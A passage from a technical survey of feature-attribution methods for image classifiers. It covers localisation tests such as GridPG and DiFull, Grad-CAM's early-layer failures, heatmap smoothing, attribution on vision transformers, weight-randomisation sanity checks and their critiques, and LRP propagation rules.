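Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity with DiFull, a test that uses four disconnected images. They also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, although only one of these corners can affect the output. A method that highlights anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, will credit both.

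DiFull is an easy test for gradient methods. The gradient for a disconnected photo is exactly zero, so these methods attribute nothing to it, however noisy the gradient is inside the connected photo. GridPG exposes this noise because all four photos can affect the output. A third version, DiPart, gives each photo its own head but lets features near the border depend on the neighbouring photo. Its results were very similar to DiFull's.

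### From the input to the last layer in seven classifiers

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) first compared methods at matching layers in two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. The later study added VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, and scored the methods across the full depth of all seven networks. The main patterns were the same in each.

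| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG towards the last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Little better than chance | Rises steadily and ends level with Grad-CAM | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance on VGG19 | Stays poor until close to the last layer, then very good | Gives credit to both photos of the repeated class |
| LRP | High | High throughout | Near-perfect at every layer |

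LRP's scores come from a configuration that passes back only positive contributions and therefore largely preserves the pattern of credit from the last layers.

At the input, gradient × input and integrated gradients never assigned attribution to a photo that could not affect the output, but they spread it almost evenly over the photos that could. Shattering fits this pattern because it leaves zero gradients at zero and scrambles the others, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ResNet152 has both residual connections and batch normalisation, so its gradients should keep far more structure than those of a plain network of the same depth, yet its input-level heatmaps localised poorly. Training may have changed how much structure the gradients keep, and pooling and striding add noise in both types of network.

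### Why Grad-CAM fails in early layers

Grad-CAM's poor scores in early layers have a different cause, its single weight $\alpha_k$ for each feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM's averaging discards where in the feature map the gradient was large. Suppose an early feature map detects vertical edges and has an activation of 1 in each of the four photos. The "dog" score depends only on the edges in the dog photo, so the gradient is 4 there and 0 in the other three. Gradient × activation gives the dog photo 4 and the others 0, so its localisation score is 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to a weight of 1 and gives each photo a score of 1, so its localisation score is only 0.25, even though the gradient in this example contains no noise.

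Edges and textures occur in almost every photo, so Grad-CAM and similar methods, when applied at the input of VGG19, highlighted edges all over the grid regardless of the class they were meant to explain. Late feature maps respond to more specific patterns, such as a dog's face, and are already close to zero in the other photos, so using a single weight per map does little harm. DiFull repeats a class in the grid, and because both photos of that class activate the same maps, the problem occurs even at the last layer.

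Many classifiers, including the ResNets, average each final feature map over all positions before they compute the class scores. Every position in a map therefore has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses no information when it averages the gradients over positions. At this layer, Grad-CAM equals gradient × activation summed over the maps, with negative totals set to zero, which is why the two methods localise equally well there.

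Averaging also suppresses noise. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, point out that gradient fluctuations with a mean of zero cancel in Grad-CAM's weights. A variant called LayerCAM instead weights each activation by the gradient at its own position. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes this as making earlier layers usable, but without averaging, the noise no longer cancels. At the input of VGG19, Rao and colleagues found LayerCAM's heatmaps weak and noisy, much like those of gradient × input.

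Users of these methods therefore have to choose between fine detail and a clear connection to the class. For a 224×224-pixel image, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives typical map sizes of 7×7 or 14×14 in late layers and 56×56 in earlier ones. It proposes using the late map to filter noise out of the more detailed early map. Other recent methods add up the maps from all layers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* objects that this includes redundant or irrelevant layers, and instead selects layers by the object's expected size relative to the feature map's grid.

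### How much of the late-layer advantage comes from explaining less

Explaining only the end of a network is an easier task, particularly in classifiers that average their final feature maps. The gradient there is the same at every position in a map, so it contains no information about location. All the localisation comes from the activations, which the convolutional layers produced during the forward pass. The plain gradient, which leaves out the activations, gave the same localisation score for every grid at this layer.

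Different methods also agree more closely at late layers. On VGG19, the localisation scores of all the methods that Rao and colleagues tested were moderately to strongly correlated at the last layer. At the input, the scores of Grad-CAM and its relatives correlated poorly with each other and with those of the gradient methods. Agreement at the last layer is weak evidence that the methods are right about the whole network, because there they all start from the same activations and explain only the classification head.

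The tests favour coarse heatmaps. GridPG only measures whether attribution falls on the correct one of four large photos, so it doesn't penalise a late layer for its low resolution. The ordinary pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, has a similar bias. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that a common implementation counts a success if any of several tied pixels lies on the object. Hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the maximum in a coarse heatmap, while a detailed one usually has a single highest pixel. In the same paper, averaging all heatmaps over blocks of 16×16 pixels narrowed the gap between the leading methods.

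An easier task and a lenient test are only part of the explanation. On some networks, simply blurring the finished heatmap restores localisation, so the gradients at the input of those networks must still contain usable information about location.

### Smoothing the heatmap

Rao and colleagues replaced each pixel's score with a weighted average of the scores around it, which requires no further runs of the network. They used a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide with a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG19, localisation at the input improved as the kernel grew, for both integrated gradients and gradient × input. With $K = 257$, integrated gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though it explained the entire network.

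The blur raises the GridPG score because positive and negative noise cancels. Suppose the pixel scores are +5, −3, +4 and −2 in the matching photo and +4, −5, +3 and −4 in another. GridPG counts only positive scores, so the matching photo gets 9 out of 16, or 56%. Averaging within each photo first gives +1 and −0.5, so the matching photo gets 100%.

Rao and colleagues offer a reason why the local averages should be meaningful. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up exactly to the output. If each part of the output effectively depends on a small region of the image, the scores in that region add up to that part's contribution, even if the individual pixel scores look random.

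The researchers also checked whether the smoothed methods succeeded and failed on the same grids as Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the localisation scores.

| Network and input-level method | No smoothing | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| VGG19, gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
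| ResNet152, integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ResNet152, gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.78 means that the two methods do well or badly on the same grids. Their heatmaps may still differ within a photo, and even a match with Grad-CAM would not prove faithfulness, because Grad-CAM makes errors on DiFull. Each photo in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so a heatmap blurred with a 257-pixel kernel can show which photo mattered but hardly which part of it. The blur also spreads some attribution across the borders between photos, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

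Smoothing did little for gradient × input on ResNet152, and Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks. Batch normalisation centres its outputs around zero, so the inputs to the next layer, and their contributions, are positive or negative more or less at random. The biases then determine whether a feature counts for or against the class, but gradient × input leaves them out. If a region contributes +4 to the class score, with −3 from the pixels and +7 from the biases, smoothing removes the noise but recovers only the −3, which GridPG counts as zero.

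To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment on VGG19 with batch normalisation. Wider kernels no longer gave a systematic improvement. Integrated gradients still benefited from smoothing on the ResNets, probably because its scores add up to the whole change in output from the baseline, including any part that the biases influence.

SmoothGrad, an older remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. It addresses shattering more directly because it averages over nearby inputs instead of neighbouring pixels. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that any such perturbation dampens fine detail, which counteracts the gradient's amplification of that detail. Rao and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to gradient × input and integrated gradients, using 15 copies per image and the best of several noise levels. Their blur localised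 better in every case except gradient × input on ResNet18, and it required much less computation.

### Vision transformers

All seven classifiers are convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which now dominate computer vision, cut the image into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, and process each patch as a token. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran GridPG at the input of four vision transformers, with 500 grids and the same 25% chance level.

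| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to attention) | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

The gradient methods are again only slightly better than chance, even though transformers have residual connections throughout. Shattering by ReLU switches cannot be the direct cause, because these models use smooth activation functions. Wróbel and colleagues trace the noise to the way a transformer layer works. For a given input $X$, the layer multiplies $X$ by a matrix and adds a constant, but the matrix itself depends on $X$, through the attention proportions, the normalisation and the activation functions. With $L(X)$ for this matrix, the product rule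 gives two terms:

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B, \qquad dF = L(X)\,dX + \big(dL(X)\big)\,X.$$

The first term describes what the layer does to this input. The second, which the paper calls operator variation, describes how the matrix would change if the input changed slightly. The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, if a layer multiplies $x$ by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the multiplier stays within 1% of 1, but near $x = 1$ the gradient swings between about −9 and 11.

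DAVE drops the second term in every layer. It computes the first term for 50 copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts and noise, some of them mirrored. It then returns each result to the original position and averages them. The shifts also remove a grid pattern that *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces to the first step of the model, where the backward signal reaches the pixels of each patch separately. DAVE had the best GridPG score on all four models, although its lead over AttnLRP on ViT-B was under two points. A drawback in principle is that dropping the second term treats the attention proportions as fixed. If a patch matters because it redirects attention to another patch, DAVE can reflect this only indirectly, through the averaging.

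Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 images with exact outlines of the objects. The table shows what share of the attribution fell on the object for three methods and four of the models. The share expected by chance is 0.18.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at the input | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
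| SmoothGrad at the input | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM near the last layer | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Plain gradients localised worse on these transformers than on ResNet-50, and slight changes to the image altered the heatmap about 3.5 times as much on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad recovered much of the lost localisation here but almost none in Wróbel and colleagues' experiment. Nishankar and colleagues counted scores of either sign and checked only whether they fell on the object, whereas GridPG, used in the other experiment, tests whether a method can tell four objects apart by class. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image may help locate the object without showing which class the evidence supports.

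Larger models do not solve the problem reliably either, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports.

Grad-CAM near the last layer kept its advantage on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues first tested it with the ordinary pointing game, using a box around each object, and it scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B. When they used exact outlines instead, only about half its attribution fell on the object. On ViT-B/16, they had to read the activations at the start of the last block, because the classification head uses only an extra token that represents the whole image, and the patch tokens at the end of that block therefore receive no gradient.

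On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than the plain gradient at the input. This model replaces the usual softmax attention with a linear form that needs less compute and combines information from the entire image at every position. Its final feature map has the same 7×7 grid as Swin-B's, but over 20 images its activations varied only about half as much across positions (0.29 against 0.56, relative to their mean). Grad-CAM takes its localisation from those activations, so reading it at a late layer helps only if the forward pass has kept information about the object at its position.

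## Randomisation tests: which layers does an explanation depend on?

A heatmap can line up with an object without reflecting anything the network learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular attribution methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to an edge detector's. The paper therefore proposed replacing a network's learned weights, or the labels it learns from, with random ones and checking whether the heatmap changes.

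Researchers can randomise chosen layers to test which ones an attribution method depends on. If randomising a layer changes the network's output but not the heatmap, the heatmap cannot explain what that layer contributes.

### Three ways to randomise a network

Cascading randomisation starts from a trained network and its heatmap for one image. It replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap for the same image. It then randomises the layer before it as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. For Inception-v3, this took 17 steps, each covering one block of layers. Independent randomisation changes one layer at a time and leaves the others at their trained values.

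The results are easiest to interpret when only the last layer is randomised. All activations before that layer stay unchanged, so any change in the pixel scores must come from the backward signal. But randomising the first layer alters activations throughout the network, which will change almost any method's heatmap.

The label test requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can achieve this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same heatmaps for both networks, those heatmaps cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels. Since the two networks can differ in every layer, this test cannot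 show which layers a method depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between heatmaps:

- The signed rank correlation compares the order of the pixel scores, from most negative to most positive.
- The absolute rank correlation first drops the signs, so it compares only the sizes of the scores.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches.
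- The fourth measure summarises the directions of edges in each part of the heatmap and correlates these summaries.

To calibrate the similarity measures, real heatmaps were compared with random noise on 50 images. For the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, all the average similarities were within 0.005 of zero. A value well above zero therefore indicates that two heatmaps share real structure.

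### Which heatmaps changed

The most controversial results concerned guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces sharp, clean heatmaps. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal through a ReLU neuron if the neuron's activation $x$ is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal $g$ itself to be positive:

$$g_{\text{passed on}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } x > 0 \text{ and } g > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

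If signals of 3, −5 and 2 reach three neurons with activations of 1, 2 and 0, ordinary backpropagation passes on 3, −5 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 3, 0 and 0. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

The table shows what Adebayo and colleagues originally reported.

| Method | Weights randomised from the output backwards | Labels shuffled before training |
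|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The image stays visible, but the signed rank correlation soon falls to about zero | Signs change, but the image stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Heatmap changes but still highlights most of the digit |

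Randomising single layers gave similar results. In another example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and guided backpropagation produced virtually the same heatmap whether the network's weights were trained or completely random.

The result for Grad-CAM depended on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, but on Inception v3 the SSIM for both methods stayed about equally high. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

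### A bug in the original experiment

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) repeated the test and obtained different heatmaps for guided backpropagation. It confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The finding that guided backpropagation does not depend on any of the weights was therefore wrong. The X-ray example may have the same problem, since it compared a trained network with one whose weights were random in every layer.

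Further tests supported the finding about late layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, the guided backpropagation heatmap did not change. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also found the heatmap almost unaffected when they randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the output backwards. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the early layers but hardly at all on the late ones. Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several forms of LRP, whose backward signal has nearly the same pattern whatever the late layers contain.

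### Why the image remains visible

Gradient × input multiplies a gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies one by the input's difference from a baseline. Even if the gradient is random, the product still has the outline of the image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying images by random numbers. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, whose black background always gets a score of zero.

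The signed and absolute rank correlations can differ when randomisation changes the signs of pixel scores but not their sizes. For example, if four scores change from 8, 4, −2 and −1 to 8, −4, 2 and −1, the absolute rank correlation is 1. The signed rank correlation is only 0.2, because one pixel that counted for the class now counts against it, and another that counted against the class now counts for it. A viewer who looks only at the brightness of the heatmap would miss these sign changes.

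Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Without it, the heatmaps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with the factor. In both versions, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the late layers, but its heatmap also contains a copy of the image that does not depend on the weights.

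Even a plain gradient can outline objects in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter across an image, followed by ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\,a_{p+d},$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, $w_d$ is the filter's weight at that position, and $a$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform region, all nine neurons are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. This happens whatever the weights are.

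### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, disputed the use of these tests to rank attribution methods. "Top-down" here means from the output backwards. Their first objection was that a method can score well simply by being noisy. For two patches from the same place in two heatmaps, SSIM is the product of a term for the averages and a term for the variation:

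$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2\,m\,m'}{k + m^2 + m'^2}\cdot\frac{h + 2c}{h + v + v'}.$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the average scores of the two patches, $v$ and $v'$ their variances, $c$ their covariance, and $k$ and $h$ small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that, if $c$ cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when $c$ is zero. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that assigned random scores would get the best possible result. They proved similar results for rank correlation and the mean squared difference.

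Noise can also hide a lack of sensitivity. Suppose a method's heatmap consists of a pattern with variance 1 that does not change under randomisation, plus noise with variance 3 that changes completely. The heatmaps before and after randomisation each have variance 4, and their covariance is 1. If their averages are equal and the constants in SSIM are negligible, SSIM is 2/8 = 0.25. Without the noise it would be 1, even though the pattern is equally insensitive in both cases.

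Shattered gradients resemble this kind of noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient does so well in these tests. Its result is correct, since the gradient does depend on every layer's weights. But the low similarity doesn't show that a person can learn anything useful about those layers from the heatmap.

This matters when developers design methods to pass randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP by making the possible labels compete for each pixel. After several blocks of the network were randomised, the LRP heatmap of a bird photo still showed the bird, while the modified method's heatmap had lost much of it. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method's settings to improve its score on such a test could favour noisier heatmaps. Lower similarity between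 the heatmaps before and after randomisation would need support from a different kind of evidence, such as a test that changes the input.

### What random late layers leave unchanged

Binder and colleagues' second objection was that even a perfect explanation should keep some of its structure. If only the late layers are random, the network is

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained early layers and $g$ for the random late ones. When $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither can $f$, whatever $g$ computes. A faithful method must then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

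The researchers illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the first 12 layers and randomising the rest five separate times. In a photo of a person holding a fish, LRP still marked the outline of the fish and the fingers but gave little credit to the lake's surface. Uniform areas such as water and grass already received little credit when the researchers explained the activations at layer 12, before the random part of the network.

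Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Consider a neuron with random weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. It receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large one is at least $K$ times as large as any small one. If the large activations together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

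$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

This is 3.2% with ten activations of 10 and ten of 1, and still only 9.3% if the number of 1s rises to 90. Regions that strongly activate the early layers therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers too. The proof covers a single neuron, but the VGG-16 heatmaps fit this pattern.

Skip connections (also called residual connections) preserve even more, because randomising a block changes only what it adds to the direct path. Suppose a class score is 10, with 8 coming from the direct path and 2 from the block. If the randomised block contributes −1 instead, the score is 7, and most of the original explanation still applies. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers inside ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated significantly with the original ones. LRP's heatmap changed a great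 deal for the randomised path but hardly at all for the direct path.

The argument about skip connections is convincing for tests that randomise one layer inside a residual network. It is weaker for cascading randomisation, which starts with the classification layer, because no skip connection bypasses that layer. When Hedström and colleagues randomised this layer in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet immediately fell to about 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. The early activations were intact, but the network no longer used them to identify the right class.

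Binder and colleagues' arguments therefore explain why heatmaps should stay partly similar, especially after the signs are dropped, but not why a heatmap should stay the same. In a photo with a dog and a cat, the dog's features might raise a trained network's "dog" score and the cat's features might lower it. Random weights could reverse both effects. A faithful heatmap would then still highlight the two animals instead of the grass, but with their signs reversed.

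### Good results in occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP, which do badly in the randomisation test, do well in a test on the trained network. They ran this test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recording how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and the LRP variants were substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients at identifying the regions that affected the class probability.

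This is good evidence that a method can be useful despite a poor randomisation score. Noise probably contributes to the gap, since it helps the gradient in one test and harms it in the other. However, the occlusion test has its own bias. Blurring changes a region with many edges much more than a patch of clear sky, so the test may favour methods that highlight edges. Most ImageNet photos also have one main object, so a method can find the important regions without distinguishing evidence for one class from evidence for another. Guided backpropagation could therefore do well on this test while depending almost entirely on the early layers.

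### The effect of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a method look insensitive to randomisation. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. The two heatmaps will then be similar even if the method describes both networks correctly.

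Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both the images and the weights that the network learns. Their corrected measure averages over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap for image $x$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The same digit image can belong to several tasks, and a method may look insensitive on one task but not on another.

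In one experiment, a network was trained to distinguish complete digits from digits with half removed. In another, a rectangle or an empty circle was added to some images, and one network was trained to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that the task required, and their heatmaps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

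A third experiment used pairs of photos. The class of one photo, such as an espresso, determined the label, while the other photo, such as a baboon, was irrelevant. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. In their examples, both methods highlighted only the relevant photo for the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photos for a random network and for the same ResNet-18 before fine-tuning.

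These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but they don't show that it depends on the late layers. The networks in each comparison could differ at every depth, and early or middle layers may have learned to suppress the irrelevant object, so the findings are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye, so it is unclear how large the differences were.

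### Revised versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues proposed changes that address noise and the preserved activations. They first reversed the order of randomisation so that it ran from the input to the output, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. The heatmaps of all methods then changed more, including those of guided backpropagation and the form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, but the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

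Randomising the layers in reverse order, starting with the first, prevents strong early activations from surviving. But once the first layer is random, every later layer receives unfamiliar activations, so a changed heatmap no longer shows that the method uses the late layers' weights. The original order is therefore more informative about which layers an explanation depends on, provided that nobody expects a similarity of zero.

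Smooth MPRT, a variant of the model parameter randomisation test, reduces the effect of noise by averaging the heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. The gradient methods lost part of their advantage, while guided backpropagation and LRP's positive-only form hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging removes only some of the noise, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is real.

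Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between heatmaps with a measure of complexity. It sorts a heatmap's scores into 100 bins, computes the share $p_i$ in each bin, and calculates the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The test measures the relative increase in the explanation's entropy after randomising the entire network. Hedström and colleagues reasoned that a random network should have a less informative explanation, with more evenly distributed scores. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the original ranking.

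The entropy depends only on the scores, not on where they are in the image. If all the credit in a heatmap moved from a dog to a cat, the entropy would stay the same and the heatmap would appear unchanged. Efficient MPRT also randomises the whole network at once, so it cannot show which layers a method depends on. Scores assigned at random ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below them.

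Hedström and colleagues also checked the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give stable results when the input or weights change slightly and clearly different results when they change severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, each revised test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods. The highest score was 0.74, and not all the differences were statistically significant. All the attribution methods in the study changed to some degree under randomisation, so their ranking depends on how much change a test requires and how the test measures that change.

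### Tests on transformers

Results for images do not carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, then applied integrated gradients to it. After they randomised the final classifier, the typical similarity between the old and new token scores was about zero. It stayed there as they randomised more layers, whether or not they multiplied the gradient by the input.

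They attribute the difference to how researchers score text, which is by summing the scores of all the entries in each token's vector. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, and the entries contain no visible pattern comparable to the outline of an object, so the multiplication leaves no recognisable copy of the input. Low similarity could still come partly from noise, so this result shows that the method depends on the late layers, not that its token scores are faithful.

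Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer-based image classifier designed to make each image patch's contribution visible. It randomises HiT from the output backwards and compares the heatmaps by rank correlation and Pearson correlation. The heatmaps changed considerably, and randomising the classification layer reduced the rank correlation more than the Pearson correlation. The heatmaps therefore don't depend only on the image, but both correlations would fall whether the changes were meaningful or just noise.

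Binder and colleagues' argument about skip connections should also apply to transformers, because randomising one block leaves in place everything that earlier blocks added to the residual stream. A faithful attribution may therefore change only a little. To interpret such a result, researchers would also need to measure how much the output changed.

### What passing and failing establish

An unchanged heatmap shows that the heatmap cannot explain what the randomised weights contributed, but only if those weights affected the output. A changed heatmap shows less, because noise, a moved highlight and a meaningful change of sign can all lower its similarity to the original. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods.

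| What is random | If the output changes but the heatmap does not | If the heatmap changes |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | The method misses how the network turns its final features into a class score | The scores depend on the last layer's weights |
| All layers from a chosen depth to the output | The method misses what these layers contribute together | The scores depend on at least one of these layers |
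| One middle layer | The method misses that layer's contribution | The scores depend on that layer, directly or through the activations it changes |
| All layers | The scores depend on the image and the network's design, not on learned weights | The scores depend on the weights at some depth |
| Training labels | The method misses what the network learned from the true labels | The scores reflect some difference between the two trained networks |

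The last layer matters most for explaining why a network predicted one class over another. In a typical classifier, all classes share the earlier layers, and only the last layer's weights turn the same features into different class scores. A heatmap that doesn't depend on those weights may still show which edges or textures the early layers detected, but it cannot show why the network predicted "dog" instead of "cat". Guided backpropagation has this limitation, although the original claim that it ignored all the weights was wrong.

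## Backward rules that lose the influence of late layers

When researchers randomise the last layer of an image classifier, several forms of LRP still produce almost the same heatmap. Sixt and colleagues traced this to how these methods treat negative contributions. If a backward rule passes on only positive contributions, every layer mixes the relevance further, and the differences between classes shrink on the way to the input.

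### Rules for negative contributions

LRP's basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 12 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3. The contributions sum to 1, so the inputs receive 36, 12 and −36. These shares still sum to 12, but each is at least 12 in magnitude because the contributions nearly cancel. Over many layers, large shares of opposite sign make a heatmap noisy.

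The z+ rule avoids this by ignoring negative contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{ji'})^+}\,R_j,$$

where $(a)^+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The three inputs now receive 9, 3 and 0. Two other attribution methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule.

The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. It multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $-\beta$, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. When $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it is the z+ rule. The γ rule instead multiplies each positive contribution (or each negative one, if the neuron's total is negative) by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance. It equals the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

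| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36 | 12 | −36 |
| γ = 0.25 | 22.5 | 7.5 | −18 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | 6 | −12 |
| z+ | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Users have turned to the z+ rule for deeper networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the αβ rule with $\alpha = 2$ worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out another problem with the αβ rule, which conserves relevance only if every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. With $\alpha = 2$, a neuron with only positive contributions would turn a relevance of 12 into 24.

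### Why the starting class stops mattering

For a given image, the activations are fixed, so the z+ rule for one layer is multiplication by a matrix $Z^+$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1. The heatmap is the product of all these matrices and the starting vector $R^{(n)}$, which contains the score of the class to be explained:

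$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\,R^{(n)}.$$

Consider a network with two neurons per layer and the same matrix in every layer:

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To explain "cat", all the relevance starts at the first neuron, and to explain "dog", it all starts at the second.

| Layers crossed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
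| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
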